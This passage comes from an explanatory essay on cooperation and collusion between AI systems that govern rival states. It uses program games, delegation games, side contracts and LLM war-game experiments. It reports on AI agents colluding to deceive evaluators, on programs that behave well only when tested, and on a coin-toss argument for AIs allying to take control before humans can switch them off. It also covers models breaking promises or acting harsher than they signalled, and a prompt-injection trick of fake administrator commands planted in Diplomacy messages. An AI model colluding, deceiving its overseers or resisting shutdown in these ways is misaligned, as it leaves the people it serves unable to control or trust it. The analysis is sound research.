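| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
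| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, the populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

Duclaux and colleagues interpret the cooperation as collusion. They have in mind AI systems that are meant to check each other. Each system is tempted to report the other, but both get more of what they want if neither does. They cite reported incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

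If ten governing systems can inspect each other well enough to keep a laboratory agreement, they can probably also work together to hide leaks. Governments that want the agreement without the collusion would need another safeguard, such as auditors who can read the same code.

The exact thresholds probably mean little outside the model. The model has only eight programs, the sharp cut-off in each one makes sudden jumps likely, and governments do not choose AI systems by copying the winners of random matches. The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, and the main results assume one answer. Under the other answer, 41 of the 1,000 populations were still defecting at full transparency when the simulation ended. In the model with partial information, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer had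 a single threshold.

### The program shown and the program running

So far, each state has run the program it shows. Suppose instead that A publishes DUPOC but runs a program that always chooses lax rules. B's program reads the published text and stays strict, so A gets 2 and B loses 1. B's government can anticipate this and use the same trick. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the programs can support only the equilibria of the ordinary game. Here, that means lax rules in both countries.

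Some computer chips can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, which lets an outsider check that software against the published text. But the outsider has to trust whoever made the chip, and the signature covers only what happened inside the computer. A minister could still ignore the program's decision and send the inspectors home. To make the ten-state agreement binding, the programs would need to control the stations' funding.

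Testing the other side's system is a weaker check. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave well on every test input and differently elsewhere, so testing deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish a test from real use.

Critch and colleagues suggest inspecting whole institutions. Representatives of each side would examine the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a signed statement that both will cooperate. The statement contains no penalty, but like the proof DUPOC searches for, it makes itself true if each institution cooperates once it knows the other will. Two companies might manage this, but rival states would have to let each other inspect their ministries.

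The results of even a successful inspection would soon be out of date, because developers keep updating AI models. A program that cooperates only with its own copy would stop cooperating after the first correction to either side's code. A proof-searching program could accept a new version, but it would need a new proof, and each update would be a chance to cheat. States could require advance notice of updates, so that the other programs could respond before a new version took effect. They could also forbid updates, but then the systems would have to keep following an inspection rule even if it turned out to be useless.

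Governments would also have to decide how much control to give up. A system's promise is worth little more than an ordinary treaty if its government can override the system at any time, but a government that can't override its system can't correct the system's mistakes. In some written scenarios, rival states avoid this problem by building one AI system together to enforce their agreement.

### Threats and rival demands

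A state can use the same kind of program to make a threat. Suppose two states dispute a fishing ground, and each can stand firm or yield. If one stands firm and the other yields, the firm state gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 3 each, and if both stand firm, they lose 9 each. This game is called *Chicken*. A state gains if it can show its rival a program that will stand firm whatever happens, because the rival then does best to yield. But both states have this incentive, and if both submit such programs, they get the worst result.

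They could agree to toss a coin for the fishing ground, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if each expects the other to back down, each expects to get 5 without the coin, so neither has a reason to agree to the toss. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements that avoid this problem. A *safe Pareto improvement* is an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the agreement, however the dispute would have turned out.

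In their example, the two sides first play the game with tokens. Each writes down a move, they reveal the moves at the same time, and a binding agreement turns each pair of moves into real actions and payments.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First stands firm, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
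| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Part of the improvement comes from the second state giving up its claim completely, which it would never do on its own. This produces payoffs of 8 and 0, and the first state then hands over part of its gain. If both states stand firm, a random draw decides whether they clash or both yield. The agreement keeps some risk of a clash because otherwise neither state would have much reason to yield. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the choice between standing firm and yielding unchanged. Each state should therefore make the move it would have made anyway, and neither needs to reveal what it expected to happen.

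Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the method on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size, and found that payments between the players made safe improvements possible much more often. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds such improvements into the programs, which replace a bad joint outcome with one that leaves nobody worse off. But the parties often have to agree on one of several safe improvements. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests, payments tended to make agreement harder, since one side can then gain at the other's expense.

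### Reading systems that resist proof

The results on proof apply to short programs written for the purpose. A governing system built on a language model is a neural network, a vast set of numbers adjusted in training. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these numbers as incomprehensible to other agents. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about what a large network will do may be difficult or impossible. So a state could have a complete copy of its rival's model and still not know how it would act in a crisis.

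In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) asked whether systems that learn could cooperate without proofs. In their simplest model, each player has one adjustable setting. A player's chance of cooperating depends on its own setting and, to some degree, on the other player's. Each player keeps changing its setting in whatever direction raises its own payoff.

If the players respond strongly enough to each other's settings, this selfish learning moves them towards cooperation, because a player that becomes more cooperative makes the other more cooperative too. With the payoffs of the laboratory example, the formula requires a player to respond to the other's setting at least half as strongly as to its own. But small neural networks did not reliably learn this responsiveness from scratch, so developers would probably have to build it in.

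Language models offer another option because they can write short programs and read each other's. Earlier attempts at reading code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament between programs that received one another's source code, the top three ignored the code and played at random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when all the names were scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but small error rates add up in larger groups. If its errors were independent,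 a system that judged each partner correctly 88 per cent of the time would have only a 32 per cent chance of judging all of nine partners correctly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the history of play.

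The researchers then calculated which type would spread if higher scores made a type more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. All the games had two players, so they could not show whether two agents would team up against a third.

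Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary language. In each round, one strategy either shared a sum equally with another or took all of it, and the decision could depend on the other strategy's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and decided what the first one required. Of the nine strategies, the one that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

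The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it. When it met its own copy, both sharing and taking were consistent with this rule, and the model chose sharing. A strategy called "cooperation coalition" finished just behind. It refused to share with exploiters or with anyone who shared with them, yet it took the whole sum from four strategies that had shared with it, including the one that always shares. The tournament banned secret recognition signals and had a neutral model apply every document as written. Neither restriction would apply to two governing systems negotiating with each other.

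## When the agents side with each other against the people they serve

Two governing systems can cooperate perfectly and still leave both their publics worse off. Whether this happens depends on what each system is trying to achieve and how well it achieves it. Computer scientists study this with a *delegation game*, a model in which several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents play with or against each other. The agents make all the moves, but every outcome has separate payoffs for the agents and the principals.

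### The audit game

Two hypothetical states each have a system that decides whether to audit the state's laboratories this year or postpone. An audit takes effort and may expose the system's own past mistakes, but a system that postpones while the other audits looks negligent. A leak in either state can reach both publics, so in this example each public gets a payoff of 2 if only one system audits.

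| | Each system gets | Each public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both audit | 3 | 4 |
| Only one postpones | 3 for the auditor, 2 for the other | 2 |
| Both postpone | 5 | 1 |

If both audit, a system that switches to postponing drops from 3 to 2. If both postpone, a system that switches to auditing drops from 5 to 3. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. Auditing earns a system 3 whatever the other does, while postponing earns more on average only if the chance that the other also postpones is above one third. Two systems that cannot communicate might well choose the safe option and audit. Once they can talk, they can agree to postpone, and each public's payoff then falls from 4 to 1, even though the systems have the same aims as before and are no less competent.

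In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate what can go wrong into four measures, each from 0 to 1. To compare two sets of preferences, they rescale the payoffs and then measure the distance between the two sets. The rescaling is needed because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten does not change what it prefers. For a system and its public, identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite ones score 0. The measures for the audit game are as follows.

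| Measure | What it compares | Both audit | Both postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A system's preferences with those of its own public | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Individual capability | What a system gets with the best and worst it could have got, given the other's choice | 1 | 1 |
| Collective alignment | Each system's preferences with the total for both systems | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Collective capability | The systems' joint result with their worst equilibrium and their best possible outcome | 0 | 1 |

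The two outcomes differ only in collective capability, and the publics do worse when it is high. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any three of the four measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. A government therefore can't conclude from its system's negotiating skill that the system is working for the public it serves.

Loyalty does not guarantee a good result for the principals either. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every agent is perfectly aligned and individually capable, yet the only equilibrium gives the principals almost the worst possible result. The prisoner's dilemma over laboratory rules is a mild example.

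Even agents that score 1 for loyalty and for both kinds of capability guarantee only a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one in which no principal could gain without another losing. The principals as a group can still do worse than they would under another outcome. Suppose two loyal systems choose the outcome with the highest joint total, and can give their states either 9 and 1 points or 6 points each. If the first system counts every point double, the unequal outcome totals 19 and the equal one 18, so they choose the unequal one. The states then get 10 points between them instead of 12, because one system expressed its state's wishes on a larger scale.

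The main theorem sets an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best total. The limit rises with misalignment, individual mistakes and failures of cooperation, and it includes a correction for differences of scale. The actual loss can move in the opposite direction from the limit. When the two systems go from auditing to postponing, they cooperate better, so the limit falls by 2 points, but each public's loss rises from 0 to 3.

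In experiments on small random games, the principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures when the other three were set at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability. The audit game is consistent with this because its systems' alignment is far below 0.9. If each system also receives *w* points for every point its public gets, the systems' best joint outcome is to audit once *w* exceeds two thirds, since 3 + 4*w* is then more than 5 + *w*. Postponing remains an equilibrium until *w* reaches 2. Between those values, two systems that can coordinate will audit, while two that cannot may get stuck postponing. Whether better coordination helps or harms the public therefore depends on how much weight the systems already give to its interests.

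Sourbut and colleagues also found that alignment was much easier to estimate from data than capability was. But their estimates use the agents' payoffs as well as the principals', and a government would have trouble observing what its system is really trying to maximise.

### Side contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem among people for forty years, the *side contract*, which is a deal between agents that their principal cannot observe. Jean Tirole set out the basic model in a working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He pointed out that a boss who hires somebody to watch a worker creates a possible coalition between the watcher and the worker.

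Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains how the model works. Put in terms of public contracts, a government hires a contractor, and only the contractor knows whether the job is easy or hard. The government has to let the contractor earn an extra profit on easy jobs, say 4, or the contractor will slack on them and claim they were hard. It then hires an inspector who sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, which lets the government withhold the 4. The inspector can hide proof but cannot forge it. An inspector on a fixed salary has no reason to hide proof without a bribe but also no reason to refuse one, and the contractor would pay up to 4 to have the proof hidden.

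The government can match the bribe by paying the inspector 4 for each proof. If the inspector finds proof half the time, this adds 2 to the inspector's average income, so the government can cut the salary by 2. An inspector who doesn't mind risk will accept, and the threat of collusion then costs the government nothing. One who dislikes risk wants extra pay because the income depends on luck. The government can also reduce the contractor's extra profit, which leaves less money for a bribe but makes the contractor work less hard.

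Governments might not have to compensate an AI system for taking on risk, because its attitude to risk depends on its training. They could also reward it with points in training, which would cost them less than paying it money. Both advantages disappear if the system ends up pursuing something other than the points.

No court will enforce a side contract, and money leaves traces, so Tirole expected most colluders to exchange favours instead. Foremen cover for their workers, for example, and the workers keep the peace in return. Defence contractors hire the officials who used to deal with them. Each side usually keeps its part of the bargain because it expects further dealings with the other. Tirole therefore saw a drawback in long relationships, which other economists had mostly praised: they make collusion easier to sustain.

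He also gave reasons why a supervisor will tend to side with the agent over the principal. The agent can see whether the supervisor has kept a promise of silence, but the principal struggles to tell whether the supervisor is loyal. People near the top also change jobs more often. Governing systems could fit this description fairly well, since ministers leave after elections, while two states' systems might deal with each other for a decade and see far more of each other's work than any minister does.

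Secrets between colluders can also make collusion harder. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) analyses agents who collude without knowing everything about each other. Each has to guess what the other would accept, and may hold out for too much. Programs that can read one another's code would have less of this problem.

Tirole's remedies are to keep relationships short, bring in outside auditors, replace discretion with fixed rules and limit rewards, for example by making agents compete for a fixed sum. Keeping relationships short may not help if a government replaces its AI system with a fresh copy of the same model, because the copy might strike the same bargain within a day.

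The audit game shows why a reward meant to deter collusion must account for side contracts. Suppose each government promises its system a bonus of 3 for auditing while the other postpones. A system now gets 6 for breaking the pact and 5 for keeping it, so postponing together is no longer an equilibrium. Both systems audit, so neither earns the bonus.

The bonus works only if the systems cannot make binding agreements with each other. If they can, and if we assume they can also trade favours point for point, they will choose the option with the highest combined payoff. Postponing together is worth 10 to the pair, compared with 8 for a lone audit with the bonus and 6 for auditing together, so they would postpone. Raising the bonus above 5 would not help the publics, because the systems would then stage a lone audit and share the proceeds.

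A contract is *collusion-proof* if the agents have nothing to gain from a side contract. The two governments could achieve this here if each paid slightly more than 2 for every audit, which would make auditing together worth more than 10. A government acting alone would have to pay slightly more than 4, because the other state's system could otherwise compensate its partner for postponing. Each government would prefer the other to pay. In Tirole's model, one principal sets every agent's rewards, but rival states have no such principal.

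Governments might hope to save money by comparing their systems' reports. If two states' laboratories use the same equipment, their systems should find similar faults, so a discrepancy would need explaining. The systems can defeat this check by agreeing on the same false report. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, study agents whose private information is correlated. The principal can reach a fully efficient result if the agents don't collude, but when they can, even the best collusion-proof contract involves some inefficiency. Governing systems built on similar models would probably have closely related information, which makes comparing their reports more attractive but also makes collusion more harmful.

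Another option is to divide the work. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can leave each with less scope to do favours for the firm it oversees. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers a supervisor who is paid to stop looking for evidence, which resembles a postponed audit more than hiding evidence does. It finds that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. AI may well make audits cheap enough, but a government would still have to ensure that someone runs them.

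### Loyal central banks and higher inflation

In the audit game, the harm comes from systems that pursue the wrong goals. Rogoff (1985), in *Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive*, found that coordination among central banks can also backfire, even when each bank pursues what is good for its country.

*Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?* (Carraro and Giavazzi, 1988) rebuilds the result in a model of two identical countries. Unions set wages for the coming year, and the central banks then decide how much money to issue. Issuing more money raises prices, which makes labour cheaper when wages are already fixed, and so raises employment. The banks want employment above its normal level because distortions in the economy keep that level too low. Unions can foresee the extra inflation, so they ask for wages that cancel its effect.

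Suppose, for illustration, that each bank wants employment 2 per cent above normal, and that its loss is the square of the employment shortfall plus the square of inflation. If one bank alone issues 1 per cent more money, employment and prices both rise by 1 per cent. Half of the price rise occurs because the currency falls and imports cost more. If both banks issue 1 per cent more money together, the exchange rate doesn't move, and prices rise by only half a per cent.

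When employment is at its normal level, a small increase in the money supply reduces the employment part of the loss at a rate of 4. For a bank acting alone, it also increases the inflation part at twice the inflation rate, so the bank stops at 2 per cent inflation, where the two rates are equal. When banks act together, the inflation part grows only half as fast, so they stop at 4 per cent. Unions expect this and raise wages to match, so employment is the same in both cases and cooperation only doubles inflation. Fear of a falling currency had restrained each bank when it acted alone, and cooperation removed that fear.

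Carraro and Giavazzi object that the low-inflation outcome was never really available. The table gives each bank's loss, so lower numbers are better.

| | Unions expected separate action | Unions expected joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Banks act separately | 8 | 22.2 |
| Banks act together | 7.2 | 20 |

Once wages are set, the banks do better by acting together, whatever the unions expected. Unions know this and expect joint action, so the banks end up with a loss of 20 instead of 8. To get 8, they would need to make a binding promise not to cooperate. But banks able to make binding promises could promise stable prices instead, which would reduce the loss to 4. Carraro and Giavazzi add that a ban on cooperation might do harm when unexpected shocks hit the economy.

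Their objection changes the advice more than it changes the worry. If two governing systems ran monetary policy and could reach an agreement in an afternoon, no union would believe a promise that they would act separately. According to Frankel (1988), Rogoff's result depends on coordination making a government's commitment to low inflation less credible. A narrower mandate would help in this model. Systems that aimed only for stable prices and normal employment would produce no inflation whether or not they cooperated. The public would be at 4, even though these systems are less aligned with the public's wishes than the banks were.

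Sourbut and colleagues' guarantee for perfectly loyal and capable agents does not cover this case, because only the agents act in their model. Here, the unions act first, based on what they expect the agents to do.

Rogoff's result is possible but does not hold for monetary policy in general. Kehoe (1986), in *International Policy Cooperation May Be Undesirable*, gives another counterexample to the belief that cooperation is desirable, and an alternative title specifies that the governments are benevolent. Fornaro and Romei (2026), in *Monetary Cooperation, Global Inflation Surges*, describe a danger of not cooperating. In their model, central banks that consider only their own country may fight a worldwide surge of inflation too hard and cause an unnecessarily deep slump, which cooperation would prevent.

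### Would very capable systems side with one another?

These models assume that principals can at least write rewards their agents will respond to. Researchers disagree about whether that would still be possible with systems much more capable than people. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, dispute whether such systems could keep each other honest.

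In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) proposes dividing large tasks among many specialised AI systems. Some systems propose plans, others look for faults in them, and people choose among the plans with the critics' advice. He argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in knowledge, role and aims. He says it is also harder if a single defector can expose the plot, if the systems can communicate only through narrow channels, and if each system answers a single question without knowing what came before. Engineers have reasons besides preventing collusion to build systems this way, since competing critics also catch mistakes.

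Yudkowsky doubts that people can get systems much smarter than themselves to betray one another. If twenty such systems all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, perhaps one that no human has thought of. Each might consider a range of minds the others could have, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. This closely resembles the programs with a level of caution in open-source game theory. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky and to more optimistic writers, describes the fear behind his view, which is that AGIs, or artificial general intelligences (systems with abilities as broad as a person's), might respect checks and balances among themselves and still act towards humans as an unchecked government.

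*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares AI systems to criminals questioned in separate rooms. Two criminals who know each other well enough can give the same alibi without having agreed on one, but a third whom they hardly know cannot. Humans would be in the third criminal's position, because they cannot reproduce the systems' reasoning and the systems cannot predict every human.

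Drexler's answer rests partly on the burden of proof. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so refuting him would take proof that collusion wins in every arrangement, not just an example of one that fails. Yudkowsky accepts that no such proof is coming and that non-colluding systems are possible in principle, but he is concerned with which systems current training methods will produce. He also accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what use they would be against stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler would use them to design and test defences before the stronger systems arrive.

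AI systems with conflicting long-term goals may still cooperate long enough to take control from humans. Some who took Drexler's side argued that such systems are natural enemies, because each wants to remake the world in its own way and one's gain is the other's loss. On this view, any alliance lasts only until one system is strong enough to break it. But suppose control of the future is worth 1 to whichever system gets it and 0 to the loser, and that humans will switch both systems off unless the two work together. If they take over and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0 if they are switched off. Both therefore gain from working together until the takeover, even though each wants the other to lose the toss.

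Neither system would gain from colluding if the other's victory were as bad for it as its own victory was good. Its own victory would then be worth 1, its rival's −1, and the coin toss 0 on average, no better than being switched off. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could use today's methods to build two systems with such precisely opposite goals. A critic replied that reversing a goal is quite easy, at least mathematically.

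Another reply is that coalitions may not divide AI systems from people. If humans still hold some power, a system might ally with them against another system, and even partly well-meaning systems could form the core of a coalition of AIs and humans. These systems would have different flaws, so a compromise among them might be better for people than any one of them alone. Yudkowsky answered that humans cannot join a pact that depends on predicting the other members' reasoning. If they could predict an AI that well, he added, they could deal with a single system and would not need several to watch each other.

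That rejoinder is weaker for ordinary alliances, because people often join coalitions with partners whose minds they can't read, relying on inspections, deposits and the prospect of future dealings. The rejoinder is stronger if the systems are so capable that they need nothing from humans.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree in large part because they picture different systems. Drexler assumes that designers control what each component knows and whom it can contact, and that people will recognise an honest warning and act on it. Yudkowsky assumes systems with lasting goals that can predict one another well and gain more from each other than from humans. Experiments on collusion among AI agents can test some of both sets of assumptions, though not with systems as capable as the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

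### Whether rival states supply the difference

AI systems that govern for rival states meet Drexler's conditions less well than their different employers and conflicting instructions might suggest.

| What makes collusion harder | Systems that govern for rival states |
|---|---|
| Many participants, any of whom can spoil the plan | Many states exist, but two may be enough for a harmful deal |
| Different histories and opposed aims | Opposed on some questions, but often trained on much the same text and sometimes built on the same model |
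| Little communication | Treaties require a great deal of it |
| One-off decisions that others cannot observe | The same states deal with each other for years and monitor the results |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Inspection and verification increase it |

A government could meet more of these conditions by cutting its system off from foreign ones, but it would also lose the treaties.

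Rivalry does give the systems opposed aims, and the audit game gives an idea of how much opposition would be enough. Suppose each system subtracts *r* times the other's payoff from its own. Postponing together is then worth 5 − 5*r*, and breaking the pact by auditing is worth 3 − 2*r*. The pact collapses when *r* is more than two thirds, which means each system must care more than two thirds as much about hurting its rival as about helping itself. Most pairs of states trade with each other and fall well short of that level of hostility.

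For rivalry between states to protect against collusion, their systems must also share it. Two states can be bitter opponents over a fishing ground while their systems share an interest in fewer audits. Officials have sometimes allied across borders in much the same way. A system shares its state's quarrels only as far as it shares its state's aims, and a system that fully shared those aims would have no wish to avoid audits. Rivalry therefore gives the least protection against systems that don't share their states' aims, which are the ones most likely to collude.

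A government that wanted more of Drexler's kind of diversity at home could buy a second system from another supplier, give it no contact with foreign systems, and have it check the first system's audits one at a time, with no memory of earlier cases. The checker would be useless as a negotiator, so the state would need both systems, and an official with the time and authority to act when their findings differed.

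## Experiments in which language models play states

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states, sometimes to test whether the models would be safe advisers and sometimes to study war and diplomacy cheaply. Usually a program describes a crisis to each model, collects its decision, works out the consequences and repeats. The models attack almost at once in some experiments but hold back and write about stability in others, and much of this difference comes from the rules of each game.

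### Attack or hold back

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a very simple game. In each round, two copies of a model each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. From best to worst, they are attacking a player who does nothing, peace, a war in which both attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. This is the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma over laboratory rules. Chupilkin calls the game a *security dilemma*, in which a state might attack solely because it fears that its rival will attack first, although the prompt refers to the players as agents and never mentions states.

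In the basic version, the players do not know how many rounds there will be. Other versions add a third player, announce exactly ten rounds, or let each player publish messages that the other can read from the next round on. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, which makes 320 games. The table gives the percentage that ended in an attack. (The rows for single models follow from the averages that Chupilkin reports with one model left out.)

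| Model | Basic version | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

A third player made war more likely with every model, but part of the rise can come from having one more player who might attack. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacks half the time, a pair goes to war in 75 per cent of games, as it did here. Three copies attacking at the same rate would go to war in 87.5 per cent of games, and the actual figure was 95. Sonnet did change its behaviour, since it never attacked in the basic version but did with three players. These results don't show whether two players would form a coalition against a third, because an attack in this game has no particular target and the three players could not send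 messages.

The timing of the wars suggests that something other than diplomacy caused the fall in the war rate from 65 to 42.5 per cent, which Chupilkin credits to signalling and reciprocity. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, as did 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages, before any model had received a message. Having a channel may have led the models to act as if their partner were friendlier, or the extra wording may have changed how they interpreted the task. After the first round, messages could prevent very few wars, because peace nearly always lasted in both versions.

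One GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, so that neither had to fear a surprise. This is a sensible arms-control measure, but the game had no way to enforce it.

The contrast between GPT-5 and Sonnet may come less from temperament than from how each interpreted the prompt, which does not specify whether points add up across rounds. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If only the current round counts, attacking is always better. But if points add up over five rounds, lasting peace is worth 10. Against a partner that will either attack at once or stay peaceful throughout, holding back is then better unless an attack is more than 87.5 per cent likely. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 stressed that attacking rules out the worst outcome, while Sonnet compared a single gain with a series of peaceful rounds.

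### Known endings and deadlines

All 80 games in which the players knew the round limit led to war, even those that Sonnet played. The limit was ten rounds in every version, so only the players' knowledge of it differed. In 60 of these games, war began in the first round. Models reasoned back from the tenth round and concluded that they should attack immediately. This is the textbook answer, but it can earn fewer points than waiting. Under the scoring above, a player that expects its partner to hold back for two rounds gets 5 points by waiting one round and then attacking, compared with 3 for attacking at once.

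Deadlines also mattered in a much richer simulation, Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a harsher one to represent an accident.

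Nine crises were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. In a typical open-ended game it went no further than nuclear posturing, but with a deadline it typically went beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear strikes. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because some of the deadline scenarios involved a threat to the regime's survival or fear of a first strike, which could have provoked a desperate response even without a deadline.

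Chupilkin's experiment changed only what the players knew about the ending, so it is better evidence of cause. Together, the two studies suggest that if governing systems reason this way, a treaty with a fixed expiry date could break down long before that date. A treaty that runs until somebody gives notice might last longer, although the notice period would also create a known end.

### Signals and promises

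Payne separated the models' signals from their actions, and so could measure how often they did what they announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini on half of them. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but once it reached the middle of the escalation ladder, 70 per cent of its actions were harsher than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of these discrepancies and still failed to adapt. A government that judged a foreign system by how well it kept routine promises could make the same mistake in a crisis.

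In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn before the deadline. The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Payne interprets this as the model's reputation for restraint becoming a weapon, but leaves open whether the model intended it, though its signal on the final turn matched the action it chose.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. The scoring gave them little reason to concede, because every game ended with a winner, by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides, and a fair compromise was worth nothing in itself. At least one scenario also included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not return.

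Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model is weak evidence, but it counts against simply assuming that two states running the same model would cooperate easily.

The board game Diplomacy gives players more reason to cooperate. Seven powers compete for territory in Europe, and none gets far without allies. They negotiate in private before they move, but their promises are not binding. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. To measure reliability, they had four models play France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked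 whether France's next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises broken.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 18.9 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 49.3 |
| To join an attack | 59.8 | 78.1 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| To support another player's units | 65.8 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 71.8 |

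All four models kept most of their promises to refrain from something and broke most of their promises to do something. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit their freedom most. The pattern probably also arises partly because promises to refrain are easier to keep. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by leaving its units where they are, which these models often did anyway. To support an ally, it must give a correct order at the right moment, and the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the orders from the models tested. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the promises it counted as broken were broken by mistake. Judges also agreed with one another only moderately in a check on 50 messages.

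Whatever the cause, the pattern suggests that governing systems with similar habits would be better at keeping a pact of restraint than at carrying out a joint project such as the ten monitoring stations, where every member has to do its part.

OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the players could not negotiate, but by only 0.65 points when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. The smaller gap could also be due to chance.

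Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that human Diplomacy players who discussed their plans, built rapport or gave reasons tended to gain more territory, although the correlations were weak. They also report that models negotiate differently from people, but that training on human games brings the models' tactics closer to human ones.

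Negotiation also gives an attacker a way to manipulate other models. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies improved a relationship 11 per cent of the time. A fake command from an administrator, inserted in a diplomatic message, succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The targets were all copies of Mistral Small, a fairly weak model, and had no instructions about resisting such tricks. Even so, an apparent alliance between two governing systems could be one system controlling the other.

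### Cooperative language and harsher choices

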